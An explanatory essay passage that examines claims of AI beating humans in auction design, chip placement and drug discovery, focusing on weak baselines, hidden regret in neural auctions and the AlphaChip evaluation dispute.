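*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared the searches that different research groups had used and found no common standard. RegretNet's search tried 1,000 starting points and took 2,000 steps from each. The search for RegretFormer, a later network with higher reported revenue, used one starting point and 1,000 steps. The search for a third network, ALGnet, took much smaller steps than either.

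You and colleagues then swapped the searches in a setting with three bidders and ten items. RegretFormer's regret was 5.17 thousandths under its own search and 144.02 thousandths under ALGnet's. RegretNet's search found only 10.59 thousandths, despite its many starting points and steps. More computing power alone doesn't solve the problem, because a search with large steps can keep jumping over the most profitable lies.

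ALGnet's own search was also inadequate, because it stopped too early. In the same setting, its estimate of regret was 1.56 thousandths, but this rose to 4.67 thousandths when You and colleagues let the search run until the estimate levelled off. Running the search that long took 216.9 hours with five bidders and ten items.

For a faster check, You and colleagues tested lies about one item at a time. This takes only 1,000 trials per item, and the best such lie gives a lower bound on the true regret. For ALGnet with three bidders and ten items, the bound was 2.17 thousandths, so the reported 1.56 thousandths was too low. They then started a full search from the best lies for individual items, which reproduced in 1.19 hours the estimate that had taken 216.9 hours.

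Measured with this method, RegretFormer's regret with three bidders and ten items was 365.80 thousandths, about 71 times the original figure. If each item were worth up to £1,000, the regret would be about £366 instead of the reported £5 or so, in an auction that supposedly earns £6,180.

In *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention*, Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues (2022) asked whether their network, RegretFormer, earned more only because its regret was harder to measure. They tried the lies that searches had found for two other networks on RegretFormer and saw no sign of hidden regret. The test was sensible, but it could only reveal lies that also looked profitable in the other auctions.

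### What happens to the revenue comparison

With three bidders and ten items, RegretFormer's revenue is 6.18, which is 16 percent more than the 5.31 from selling each item in a separate Myerson auction. But the 6.18 figure is based on honest bids, and RegretFormer gives bidders a strong reason to lie. Nobody has shown what it would earn if they did. The 5.31 figure doesn't depend on assuming honesty, because honest bidding is in the bidders' interest in a Myerson auction.

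Even a revenue lead much larger than an auction's regret might not survive if the auction were exactly truthful. In the one-bidder setting where RegretNet beat the theoretical maximum, You and colleagues measured its regret at 0.00023, and its revenue exceeded the maximum by more than ten times that amount.

Whether RegretNet earned more than separate Myerson auctions in Ivanov and colleagues' tests depended on how much regret a seller would accept. They trained networks with a limit on total regret, set as a share of revenue. With three bidders and ten items, RegretNet earned 5.59 under a limit of 0.1 percent, 5 percent more than the Myerson auctions, but only 5.02 under a limit of 0.01 percent, 5 percent less. RegretFormer still earned more than the Myerson auctions under the tighter limit, with 5.745, but that result relies on the search that later proved unreliable. In the two-bidder,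 two-item version with the tighter limit, You and colleagues found more than 400 times the regret that RegretFormer's own search had found. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that classic auctions may earn more when a seller can't tolerate violations.

The evidence for the original RegretNet is much stronger than the evidence for RegretFormer. With three bidders and ten items, a search by You and colleagues found the same regret as RegretNet's own search, 0.00162, and RegretNet's revenue of 5.54 is 4 percent above that of separate Myerson auctions. Undetected regret probably doesn't explain that lead, although an exactly truthful version might earn less. With five bidders and ten items, RegretNet earned 6.76, barely more than the 6.72 from separate Myerson auctions (0.672 per item, by the same calculation that gave 5/12 for two bidders). This fits the theory that separate Myerson auctions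 become harder to beat as bidders are added.

### Auctions that are truthful by construction

One remedy is to calculate the largest possible gain from lying instead of searching for it. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) translated a trained network into a mathematical program that a solver can maximise exactly. For particular sets of bidder values, the solver gives a guaranteed limit on what a bidder could gain by lying. Ordinary searches found gains only 53 to 84 percent as large as this limit, even in auctions with at most two bidders and two items. The method required changes to RegretNet's design, and the largest auctions tested had three bidders and three items.

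Another remedy is to build the network so that bidders can't gain by lying. With one bidder, the network can learn a menu of options with fixed prices and give the bidder the option that is best for them according to their bid. A false bid doesn't change the prices, so it can't get the bidder a better option. Dütting and colleagues included a network of this kind, RochetNet, alongside RegretNet.

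With several bidders, two of them might choose the same item. The 2022 auction by Curry and colleagues avoids this by learning a list of complete allocations, each specifying who gets what. Every allocation has a fixed bonus, and the auction picks the allocation for which the bidders' values plus the bonus add up to the most. Each bidder pays the amount by which their presence lowers the rest of that total. Bidders therefore do best by reporting their true values, but many truthful auctions don't fit this format. With three bidders and ten items, the learned auction earned 5.345, less than 1 percent more than separate Myerson auctions, and with five bidders it did not beat them. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* that built-in constraints often reduce revenue and that formal verification is hard to scale.

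GemNet, a network from 2024, loses less revenue. It gives each bidder a menu that depends only on the other bidders' bids, and a correction after training prevents two bidders from choosing the same item. In *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026) calculated a ceiling on what any truthful auction can earn. The ceiling is within 1.8 percent of GemNet's revenue for two bidders and two items, and within 3.7 percent for three bidders and two items, so no truthful auction, whether designed by a person or a program, can earn much more in these settings. They also found that networks such as RegretNet, which Parkes helped develop, can exceed the ceiling, which means that part of their reported revenue comes from violating truthfulness.

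Neural networks can also improve on Myerson's method when its main assumption fails. The method assumes that bidders' values are independent, but two oil companies bidding for the same field will probably make similar estimates. His rule may then no longer be truthful, because raising a bid can turn a winner into a loser. Guo and colleagues trained small networks to imitate the rule, used a solver to check that this could never happen, and repaired the networks that failed. In their main comparison, average revenue was 0.26 percent below a ceiling that no truthful auction can reach. The best competing method, a version of RegretNet that they had also made exactly truthful, was 2.7 percent below it. Hidden regret can't explain the difference, because bidders can't gain by misreporting their values in either auction.

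## Does AI design chips better than engineers?

Researchers can calculate an upper bound on what any truthful auction could earn, at least for a few items. Nobody knows the best possible layout for a real chip, so engineers can only judge a layout by comparing it with other layouts.

The best-known claim is about Google's layout program, now called AlphaChip, and specialists have argued about it since 2021. In tests on public designs, researchers outside Google found that human experts and a commercial tool usually produced better layouts, and that a method from the 1980s did about as well or better with far less computing power. AlphaChip's developers report that it beats engineers and commercial tools on Google's own chips. Outsiders can't check this, because Google hasn't released those designs.

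### How AlphaChip places components

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or a computing core. A block can contain a few hundred large components called macros, which are mostly memory, and a much larger number of tiny logic gates called standard cells. Macro placement means choosing where each macro goes. Software then fits the standard cells around the macros and chooses the exact path of each wire, which is called routing. A badly placed macro makes wires longer, which slows signals down and uses more power.

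The measures that matter are only available after routing, and include total wire length, power, standard cell area, and timing. Signals on a chip have to arrive before the next tick of its clock. The worst timing miss is how late the latest signal arrives, and the total timing miss is the combined lateness of all late signals.

AlphaChip earns a higher reward for a layout with a lower proxy cost, a proxy metric that is quick to calculate:

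proxy cost = wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density

Congestion estimates how many wires must pass through the same area, and density measures how tightly packed the components are. The weights λ and γ set how much each counts. To estimate wire length, the program draws the smallest rectangle around each set of points that need connecting, then adds the rectangle's width and height. For three points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 5), this gives 3 + 5 = 8.

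*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, a 2021 *Nature* paper, treats placement as a game. The program divides the block into a grid and places the macros one at a time, only in positions that don't break any hard limits. After placing them all, it arranges clusters of standard cells with a simple method that treats the wires as springs, then calculates the proxy cost.

The paper's claim of "under six hours" covers only fine-tuning, AlphaChip's further training on each new block. It excludes the 48 hours of pre-training on 20 other blocks. That is reasonable for a company that pre-trains once and then lays out many blocks, but a company designing a single chip would have to count those hours.

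### Google's three baselines

The Nature paper compared AlphaChip with Google's engineers, a program called RePlAce and simulated annealing.

The engineers were an expert baseline, and the results against them were mixed. Besides the timing results, AlphaChip's layouts used less power on three of the five blocks and had shorter wires on three. In *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, Markov (2024) objects that the AlphaChip paper doesn't describe the engineers' qualifications or how much effort they put in. Without that information, readers can't tell whether another good team would have done better.

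RePlAce, from the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), models components as electric charges that push each other apart, while keeping the wires short. AlphaChip's worst timing miss was smaller on all five blocks, but RePlAce's wires were shorter on three. Markov argues that Google handicapped RePlAce by giving it clusters of standard cells, when its designers meant it to place each cell separately. Goldie and two colleagues, who developed AlphaChip, say they corresponded extensively with one of RePlAce's creators to make sure they used the right settings.

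Simulated annealing starts from any layout and makes small random changes, such as swapping two macros. If a change lowers the proxy cost, the program keeps it. If a change raises the cost, the program sometimes keeps it anyway, because a program that accepted only improvements could get stuck with a mediocre layout that no single swap would improve. In the standard version,

probability of keeping a worse layout = e^(−Δ/T)

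Here Δ is the rise in cost and T is a "temperature" that the program gradually lowers. If a swap raises the cost by 0.005, the program keeps it 37 percent of the time when T is 0.005, but only 0.7 percent of the time when T has fallen to 0.001. It therefore tries very different layouts early and makes only small refinements at the end.

Annealing can easily become a weak baseline by accident, because its results depend on the kinds of changes it can make, the layout it starts from and how long it runs. Markov also notes that Google's paper doesn't give timing, power or the other final measures for its annealing layouts.

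Other researchers couldn't simply repeat the comparison. Google released code in January 2022, seven months after the paper appeared, but it never released the five test blocks or the 20 practice blocks, which come from its AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). According to Markov, it didn't release its annealing code either. Google released two other parts of the code, including the one that calculates the proxy cost, only as files that people can run but not read. Goldie and colleagues reply that the release is enough to reproduce the method, and that a separate team at Google replicated the paper's results before publishing the code.

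### Rival tests in 2022 and 2023

Some researchers at Google doubted the annealing baseline and built a better one. Their 2022 study, *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement*, gave annealing two extra kinds of move and better starting layouts. They tested it on 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits from IBM, and concluded that annealing beat Google's method.

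Google declined to publish the study. Goldie and colleagues quote an internal committee's verdict that the study's conclusions were "not scientifically backed by the experiments". They also say they gave the committee short scripts that produced much better AlphaChip results than the study had reported, and that these results beat the study's improved annealing.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at UCSD then ran the first large test outside Google, published as *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). They reconstructed the parts of the program that Google hadn't released in readable form, and used three modern public designs, each in two manufacturing technologies, and the IBM circuits. According to Markov's summary, both annealing and commercial tools outperformed Google's program on the modern designs.

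Markov combined the two studies in a preprint, *The False Dawn* (2023), and published a revised version in 2024. He concluded that Google's method was worse than human designers, annealing and commercial software. In September 2023, Nature added a note to the original paper saying that people had questioned its performance claims and that the editors were investigating. A year later the journal removed the note and published an addendum by the paper's authors. Google DeepMind announced the addendum, named the program AlphaChip and released a pre-trained version. Markov says the addendum resolved none of the major concerns, whereas Goldie and colleagues say Nature investigated and found entirely in their favour.

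Markov's article also reports fraud allegations from a former Google employee's lawsuit. Goldie and colleagues deny misconduct and cite a court declaration that the employee told a Google investigator he had no evidence of fraud. Researchers can test the strength of the baselines without settling these allegations.

Most people in this dispute have a stake in the outcome, so public data and repeatable tests are more valuable than any participant's verdict. Goldie and colleagues built AlphaChip. Kahng, the senior researcher on the UCSD team, helped create RePlAce. Markov co-wrote the unpublished Google study, and Goldie and colleagues complain that he didn't disclose this or his senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing software.

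### The developers' objections

Goldie and colleagues objected mainly that the program in the 2023 test had not been pre-trained. They compared this to judging AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, by a version that had never seen a game. In their own experiment on Ariane, a public processor design, a program without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the result that a pre-trained one reached in six.

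Goldie and colleagues also objected that the UCSD team used less computing power than the Nature experiments. AlphaChip learns from practice layouts that many copies of the program produce in parallel. The Nature experiments used 512 copies and 16 graphics processors (GPUs), while the UCSD team used 26 copies and eight GPUs. Goldie and colleagues also said the team stopped training too early on all four designs for which it had published training curves.

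Their last major objection was that the 2023 test used older chip technology than Google had. Chip technologies are named in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a newer generation with smaller components. The test used 45 nm and 12 nm technology, whereas Google's blocks were at 7 nm or below. Wiring gets congested more easily in newer chips, so a proxy cost that suits them may need adjusting for older ones.

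These objections to the 2023 test were reasonable, and Cheng, Kahng and colleagues ran new experiments to address them. A journal accepted their paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in December 2025.

| Objection to the 2023 test | What the updated test did |
|---|---|
| No pre-training | Started from Google's own pre-trained version, which had practised on 20 TPU blocks |
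| 26 parallel copies instead of 512, and 8 GPUs instead of 16 | Used 256 copies but still 8 GPUs |
| Training stopped too early | Allowed 400 rounds of training, twice the number Google suggests, and repeated failed runs |
| Only 45 nm and 12 nm technology | Added 7 nm designs, including a public one from Google |

Cheng and colleagues still used less computing power than the Nature experiments did. They argue that this made training slower but no worse, and point to a 2022 paper in which AlphaChip's developers recommend a setup with eight GPUs. On Google's public version of Ariane, their runs reached a proxy cost of 0.761 with pre-training and 0.772 without, both better than the 0.787 in Google's own published example. A badly underpowered version of AlphaChip probably wouldn't have beaten Google's result.

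The new experiments suggest that Goldie and colleagues were partly right about pre-training. It cut wire length by 31 percent on BlackParrot, a larger processor design, at 45 nm. On a test case with 532 macros, training failed altogether without it. The 2023 result therefore underestimated AlphaChip on large designs. On the much smaller Ariane, however, Cheng and colleagues found that pre-training made little difference to how long the program took to learn, unlike in Google's experiment.

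One criticism from 2023 also failed to hold up. The UCSD team had found that AlphaChip's wires were up to 10 percent shorter when the program received clusters based on a rough layout from commercial software, which suggested the software contributed to AlphaChip's results. Goldie and colleagues found no such benefit on a TPU block. In the updated test, removing the rough layout also made little difference.

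### Results with the stronger baselines

Cheng and colleagues also improved annealing, so AlphaChip was compared with a stronger baseline than in 2023. They ran 80 copies of the annealing program at once. At nine points during each run, the program replaced the other layouts with copies of the best eight, a technique from 1994 called "go with the winners". The new version used a quarter as many copies as the old one and reached a proxy cost up to 26 percent lower.

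The human layouts came from specialists at IBM Research, ETH Zurich and UCSD, who took less than 12 hours per design. This is an expert baseline with a stated time limit, which the Nature paper didn't provide.

The main test had nine cases, with three designs in each of three technologies (45 nm, 12 nm and an academic 7 nm version). The designs were Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool Group, which has the most components.

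Annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of the nine cases. The other three were all on MemPool Group. In the detailed figures, the pre-trained version of AlphaChip had the lowest cost in all three, although Cheng and colleagues' summary lists a version trained from scratch as the best in one of them. Annealing takes longer to find good layouts when there are more components, and Cheng and colleagues limited it to 12 hours, so AlphaChip may have a real advantage over it on some large designs.

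AlphaChip did better against annealing on timing than on proxy cost. Cheng and colleagues write that the pre-trained version had a smaller total timing miss in six of the nine cases, though their detailed figures seem to support only five. Annealing produced shorter wires in seven of the nine.

AlphaChip did worse against human experts. In five of the six cases with large designs, the experts' layouts beat AlphaChip's on every final measure. In the sixth, they lost only on standard-cell area, by 0.05 percent. Results for the smaller Ariane design were more mixed. In the 7 nm version, AlphaChip's wires were 14 percent shorter than the experts', but its layout missed the timing targets by a larger total.

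Cheng and colleagues also tested Google's public 7 nm version of Ariane. Its files lack the information needed for a full evaluation, so the researchers estimated wire length after placing all the cells. The estimate was 14 percent lower for annealing than for AlphaChip.

According to the Nature addendum, Google uses AlphaChip on blocks with more than 500 macros. To test this size, Cheng and colleagues joined four copies of Ariane to make the 532-macro design. Annealing produced wires 12 percent shorter than AlphaChip's and took ten hours instead of 189. Four copies of a processor are more repetitive than a typical large block, so this test is weaker evidence of how AlphaChip performs on Google's products than a test on a real TPU block would be.

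### One design in detail

BlackParrot at 45 nm, which has 220 macros and at least 686,000 standard cells, shows how much the verdict depends on the measure. Lower values are better in every column of the table.

| Layout | Computing (CPU-hours) | Proxy cost | Wire length (m) | Worst timing miss (trillionths of a second) | Total timing miss (billionths of a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 21,507 | 0.970 | 33.2 | 230 | 1,487 |
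| Simulated annealing | 896 | 0.878 | 28.9 | 230 | 3,013 |
| RePlAce, 2024 version | 0.31 | 1.151 | 26.9 | 191 | 868 |
| Commercial tool (Cadence) | 2.64 | 1.024 | 23.1 | 144 | 356 |
| Human experts | not applicable | 1.263 | 25.9 | 97 | 322 |

A CPU-hour is one hour of work by an ordinary processor. AlphaChip used 256 processors to produce practice layouts and eight GPUs, which Cheng and colleagues count as ten processors each. These ran for 64.01 hours, for a total of (256 + 8 × 10) × 64.01 = 21,507 CPU-hours. That is 24 times what annealing used and about 8,100 times what the commercial tool used, and it doesn't include Google's pre-training.

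At this cost, AlphaChip produced the longest wires of any method in the table. They were 15 percent longer than annealing's, 28 percent longer than the human experts' and 43 percent longer than the commercial tool's.

The human experts had the worst proxy cost and the best timing. AlphaChip's proxy cost was 0.970, the sum of its wire-length score of 0.066, half its congestion of 1.053 and half its density of 0.755. The experts had a lower wire-length score of 0.054, but the formula penalised them heavily for packing components tightly. Their layout still worked better after routing.

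Annealing had the lowest proxy cost but by far the largest total timing miss, so it minimised the proxy cost better than AlphaChip but didn't clearly produce a better chip. This comparison matters to researchers who want to know whether reinforcement learning adds anything, because both methods have the same objective. Comparisons with the commercial tool and the experts are more relevant to a company choosing how to lay out its next chip.

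Cheng and colleagues tested how far the proxy can mislead by ranking 30 AlphaChip layouts of the 7 nm Ariane, all with fairly low proxy costs, on each measure. The rank correlation between proxy cost and wire length after routing was 0.402, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. For total timing miss it was only 0.090. In a pair of these layouts, the one with the lower proxy cost would have shorter wires about 70 percent of the time, but a smaller total timing miss only about 55 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

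Goldie and colleagues had answered a similar criticism in the 2023 study by pointing out that weak correlations are common in machine learning, and that language models learn useful skills from the noisy task of guessing the next word. They also objected that the study had left out layouts with high proxy costs. That is a fair point, because a proxy can be useful for ruling out terrible layouts even if it can't rank good ones. But comparing AlphaChip with experts means comparing good layouts, which requires a measure that can tell them apart.

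Timing results also vary a lot by chance. Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the same design, and the total timing miss ranged from about 59 to 355 billionths of a second. AlphaChip averaged 160, while ten annealing runs on that design averaged 94. A single run is therefore weak evidence that either method is better on timing. This also applies to AlphaChip's timing wins in the Nature paper, which covered only five blocks.

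### Was the commercial tool available in time?

A baseline can also be unfair because it is too new. Goldie and colleagues complained that the 2023 study compared their method, AlphaChip, with commercial software that was released years after it and whose developers might have borrowed from it.

Cheng and colleagues answered by running three versions of the Cadence tool, including version 19.1, on the 7 nm Ariane. They say Cadence has offered this placement feature since 2019, before the first AlphaChip preprint. Version 19.1 produced wires 13 percent shorter than AlphaChip's, although its total timing miss was larger. At least on this design, a commercial tool already available at the time could have been a strong baseline for wire length.

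The answer is less clear for RePlAce. Goldie and colleagues point out that even the weakened AlphaChip in the 2023 study beat it, but both that study and the Nature paper used an older version of RePlAce. In the updated test, the 2024 version produced shorter wires than pre-trained AlphaChip in six of the nine cases and never needed more than an hour on one processor. Google's paper can't be faulted for not testing against 2024 software, but anyone who says today that AlphaChip beats RePlAce is relying on an outdated baseline.

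### Google's private comparisons

The best evidence for AlphaChip is a study that Google hasn't published in full. Goldie and colleagues describe it briefly in a footnote. In May 2020, they compared AlphaChip with human experts and two leading commercial tools on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts on their final measures without knowing who or what had produced them, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings.

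AlphaChip beat one commercial tool on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. It beat the other on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. If AlphaChip and the first tool were equally good, a score of 13 to 4 or better would happen by luck about one time in 40. AlphaChip had the best layout most often, followed by the human experts.

This comparison is better designed than the one in Nature, because it used four times as many blocks and the judges didn't know which layout was which. But Goldie and colleagues don't give the score against the human experts, the measurements behind the rankings, or the time and computing power each side had. They say licence agreements prevented them from publishing comparisons with commercial tools. That would explain why they don't name the tools, but not why they leave out the score against their own engineers.

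Google has also put AlphaChip's layouts into real products. According to Goldie and colleagues, the company used 10 of them in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium, and AlphaChip's lead over human experts grew each time. Markov suggested that Google might be using inferior layouts to support its research paper. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, because the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project, and say they took a long time to win the chip team's trust.

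Google probably wouldn't knowingly damage its chips to defend a paper, so its growing use of AlphaChip is good evidence that the layouts meet a demanding team's standards. It is weaker evidence that they are better than any alternative, since a company might also adopt a program that only matches its engineers but saves them weeks of work. It also doesn't show what the same team would have achieved with a well-tuned annealing program or the latest commercial tool.

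Both sets of results could be correct. AlphaChip was trained on TPU blocks, so it may do better on new TPU blocks than on an academic processor. Google may also use a better version than the one Cheng and colleagues tested. AlphaChip's developers now recommend a newer program, DREAMPlace, for arranging the standard cells, but Cheng and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because they wanted to evaluate the method in the Nature paper.

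Google could settle much of this by running AlphaChip on public designs and publishing the results. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported that it asked Google and DeepMind for such benchmarks and didn't get them. In an earlier report in the magazine, the chip-design researcher Patrick Madden argued that companies can share their results on public designs with one another while keeping their methods secret. Goldie and colleagues reply that they did report results on Ariane and on one public contest benchmark, and that no open designs exist for the newest technologies. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published study in which anyone outside Google had reproduced the Nature paper's claims.

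### OpenAI's circuits for its own chip and AMD's

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which makes claims about a different part of chip design. AlphaChip decides where to place the parts of a finished circuit, whereas OpenAI's models changed the circuits themselves, for example by finding a way to multiply two numbers with fewer logic gates.

Some of the circuits belong to Jalapeño, OpenAI's first custom chip for running AI models. OpenAI had already said in August that AI helped optimise the chip's arithmetic circuits. According to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news account of the November report, the models' changes cut the standard-cell area of the chip's vector unit by an estimated 13 percent and that of its matrix unit by 10 percent. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15 percent less area and finished in one clock cycle instead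 of two, so neither improvement came from sacrificing the other.

The baseline here is an earlier version of OpenAI's own circuits. This was the company's first chip, so its engineers may have left more room for improvement than a team that had refined similar circuits over many generations. The percentages measure how much AI improved these circuits, not how they compare with the best multipliers at an established chip company.

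The work with the chipmaker AMD had a stronger baseline, because OpenAI's models started from a design that AMD had already optimised heavily. The models rewrote the code that describes important blocks of AMD's flagship graphics processor, and 凤凰网 reports that this improved power, performance and area by up to 14 percent. Gains on a flagship AMD central processing unit were smaller, in single digits. AMD has already included some of the graphics changes in a design recently sent for manufacture. AMD was OpenAI's partner, not an independent judge, but it has a lot to lose from putting a bad circuit into a flagship product.

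"Up to 14 percent" is the best result, not the average. Ferreira (2026) omits "up to" from the headline *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (power, performance and area) and applies the figure to the whole processor design. A 14 percent improvement in one block could make little difference to a processor with many blocks.

Starting from an excellent design also doesn't mean the engineers and the models had equal time and resources. AMD's engineers might have found some of the same improvements with the extra months to work on those blocks. OpenAI says its models achieved in under five months what would normally take about a year. That estimate is based on past work, and it doesn't specify how many engineers worked on each side or how much computing power the models used. A direct test would give a second AMD team the same starting design, software and five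 months, but no AI models.

OpenAI uses more modest wording than Google, describing the Jalapeño changes as "expert-level design improvements" rather than superhuman. The AMD result supports that description well, because improving a design that professionals have already refined takes considerable skill. It also shows that AI can be valuable to chip designers without being better than they are, since AMD can add the models' improvements to its engineers' work.

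## Does AI design drugs better or faster than chemists?

Nobody can calculate whether a new drug will help patients. Finding out takes years of laboratory work and clinical trials, so most claims that AI designs drugs better or faster than chemists are based on an early stage of that work or on a comparison with a historical baseline, such as the industry's average time to find a molecule.

AI can find working molecules quickly. Whether it beats a good team of chemists is still unknown, because nobody appears to have published a comparison in which both design drugs for the same target and make the same number of molecules.

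### From target to clinical trial

Most drug projects start with a target, usually a protein that contributes to a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that attaches to the target and changes what it does. The first molecules with any effect are called "hits". Chemists then alter a hit a few atoms at a time to make it more potent, safer and easier for the body to absorb, until one version is good enough to become a drug candidate.

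After safety tests in animals, the candidate goes into trials with people. Phase I mainly tests safety. Phase II looks for signs that the drug works and for the right dose, and phase III tests it on many more patients.

"Faster" and "better" need different baselines. To show that an AI system is faster, a company would have to time it against chemists who work on the same target, start from the same published knowledge and stop at the same stage. To show that it is better, the company would have to use the same laboratory tests to compare the system's molecule with the best one chemists have made for that target. A quick project can produce a mediocre molecule, so evidence for one claim isn't evidence for the other.

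### Insilico's DDR1 molecules

One of the best-known early claims concerns DDR1, a protein linked to the build-up of scar tissue in organs (fibrosis). In *Deep learning enables rapid identification of potent DDR1 kinase inhibitors* (2019), Zhavoronkov, Ivanenkov and colleagues reported that the program GENTRL had designed molecules that block DDR1. Most of the team worked for Insilico Medicine, an AI drug company. Design took 21 days, and the team had made and tested six molecules by day 46.

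GENTRL first learned the general structure of drug-like molecules from a large database. Insilico then trained it on known inhibitors (blockers) of DDR1 and other kinases, the protein family that includes DDR1. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded GENTRL for molecules that resembled recently patented compounds, kinase inhibitors in general, and DDR1 inhibitors in particular. The reward was a proxy metric because it measured a molecule's resemblance to successful ones rather than its ability to block DDR1.

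The program produced 30,000 structures. The researchers narrowed these down to 40 with filters and other models, then picked six that looked practical to make. According to *MolFilterGAN*, a paper about software for sorting AI-designed molecules, human experts also inspected the candidates by eye. People therefore deserve some of the credit for the six.

Two of the six blocked DDR1 strongly, with IC50 values of 10 and 21 nanomolar. The IC50 is the concentration that halves the protein's activity, so a lower value means a more potent molecule. Two others were weaker, and two didn't work. The best one, compound 1, also reached the bloodstream in mice, though the researchers wrote that the molecules might need further improvement.

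Zhavoronkov and colleagues compared GENTRL with "a traditional drug discovery approach", but no chemists competed against it. Drug Target Review's *AI designed, synthesised and validated new drug in 46 days* reports their estimate that GENTRL was 15 times faster than a typical drug company, which implies a baseline of 15 × 46 = 690 days, or nearly two years. But GENTRL's target, DDR1, was fairly easy, because other researchers had published at least eight chemical families of inhibitors since 2013.

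### How new was compound 1?

Patrick Walters and Mark Murcko criticised the result in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2020. They pointed out that compound 1 closely resembled ponatinib, a cancer drug already on the market.

Walters had shown how to check this in *Dissecting the Hype With Cheminformatics*, which searches 3,147 existing drugs for the ones most like compound 1. It measures similarity in two ways, by comparing lists of small chemical features and by counting the atoms in the largest piece of structure that two molecules share. Ponatinib was the closest match.

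Ponatinib also blocks DDR1, with an IC50 of 9 nanomolar. Compound 1's IC50 of 10 nanomolar is practically the same, so GENTRL hadn't found a more potent molecule than one chemists already had. A 2013 paper had described how changes to ponatinib affect its action on DDR1. Walters concluded that compound 1's potency and its behaviour in the body were "not particularly surprising".

Zhavoronkov and Aspuru-Guzik (2020) responded in the same journal with *Reply to ‘Assessing the impact of generative AI on medicinal chemistry’*. The original paper already contained some evidence in its defence. The researchers had checked the 40 shortlisted structures against patents and found that 39 were probably not covered. They had also tested compound 1 on 44 other kinases and found it fairly selective, whereas ponatinib blocks many kinases besides DDR1. A molecule that keeps ponatinib's potency and affects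 fewer other proteins could be an improvement, although the paper didn't test the two side by side.

The two sides were partly applying different standards. A molecule can be new enough to patent and still be an obvious next step for a chemist who knows the existing drugs, so patent searches can't settle whether it was obvious. A better test would be to give several chemists the same list of known DDR1 inhibitors and 21 days, ask each for six patentable molecules, and count how many work.

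A common problem with AI-designed molecules is that they resemble known drugs, as some of Insilico's own researchers later found. *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Deep Learning Driven Generative Chemistry* (Ivanenkov, Zagribelnyy and colleagues, 2023) counted 55 recent publications on AI molecule design and reviewed the eight that included laboratory tests. One group had used AI to design an inhibitor of RIPK1, another kinase, with an IC50 of 35 nanomolar. Ivanenkov and colleagues found many similar molecules among the 1,030 known inhibitors in the training data and judged the novelty "rather low".

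The resemblance to known drugs limits what the DDR1 result can prove, although some resemblance is unavoidable when a program learns from molecules that work, and chemists borrow from known drugs too. *Autonomous molecule generation using reinforcement learning and docking* points out that methods such as GENTRL need plenty of experimental data about the target, which researchers usually don't have for a new one. Success on DDR1 is therefore weak evidence that these methods would work on new targets, where chemists need the most help.

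### DSP-1181 and the average of 4.5 years

The next claim, about speed, came in January 2020, when the Japanese drug maker Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma and the British AI company Exscientia announced that DSP-1181, a molecule for obsessive-compulsive disorder, was entering a phase I trial. Their joint press release, *Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma & Exscientia* (2020), says that the exploratory research took less than 12 months, compared with a "typical average of 4.5 years".

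The 4.5-year baseline comes from a 2010 paper on the productivity of the whole drug industry, so it was ten years old and not specific to this target. An average like this combines easy and difficult projects. As an invented example, if half of all projects start from well-studied targets and take 2 years, and the other half start from new targets and take 7, the average is 4.5 years. An AI project on a well-studied target that finishes in one year takes 78 percent less time than average, but only 50 percent less than similar projects.

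DSP-1181 was probably one of the easier projects. It activates the serotonin 5-HT1A receptor, which belongs to a group of targets that Sumitomo already knew well. The press release credits both Sumitomo's "deep experience" with these targets and Exscientia's software. No second Sumitomo team worked on the same receptor without the software, so nobody can tell how much time the experience and the software each saved.

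The average also doesn't show how much work went into each year. Exscientia's team made and tested 350 molecules, about seven a week. A company can shorten a project without AI by hiring more chemists or by acting on results without waiting for a meeting. Selection also affects the comparison, because companies are more likely to issue a press release about a project that took one year than about one that took five.

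A later commentary on AI in drug design also overstates the claim. *AI/ML methodologies and the future* (Bienstock, 2025) says DSP-1181 took only 12 months to develop "to phase 1 clinical trials". The press release claimed 12 months only for the exploratory research, which comes before the safety tests a drug must pass to enter a trial.

In *AI drug discovery*, CAS, an organisation that catalogues chemical substances, then examined how new the molecule was. The companies hadn't published its exact structure, so CAS looked at a patent from the project. The patent specifically claims three molecules, all with the same basic shape as haloperidol, an antipsychotic that US regulators approved in 1967. It gives test results for 38 molecules, and 22 of them share that shape. CAS concluded that chemists "more than likely" would have found the molecule by traditional means.

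That conclusion is plausible but goes further than the evidence. Two molecules with the same arrangement of rings can behave very differently in the body, and the difficult part may have been choosing what to attach to the rings. CAS's analysis also doesn't cover how long chemists would have taken, although the companies' claim was about speed.

Sumitomo disclosed in January 2022 that it had abandoned DSP-1181, which had failed to meet its trial's criteria, according to Endpoints News' *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short*. Exscientia later wound down the trial of its own cancer drug, EXS-21546. A dermatitis drug from BenevolentAI, another British company, did no better than a placebo.

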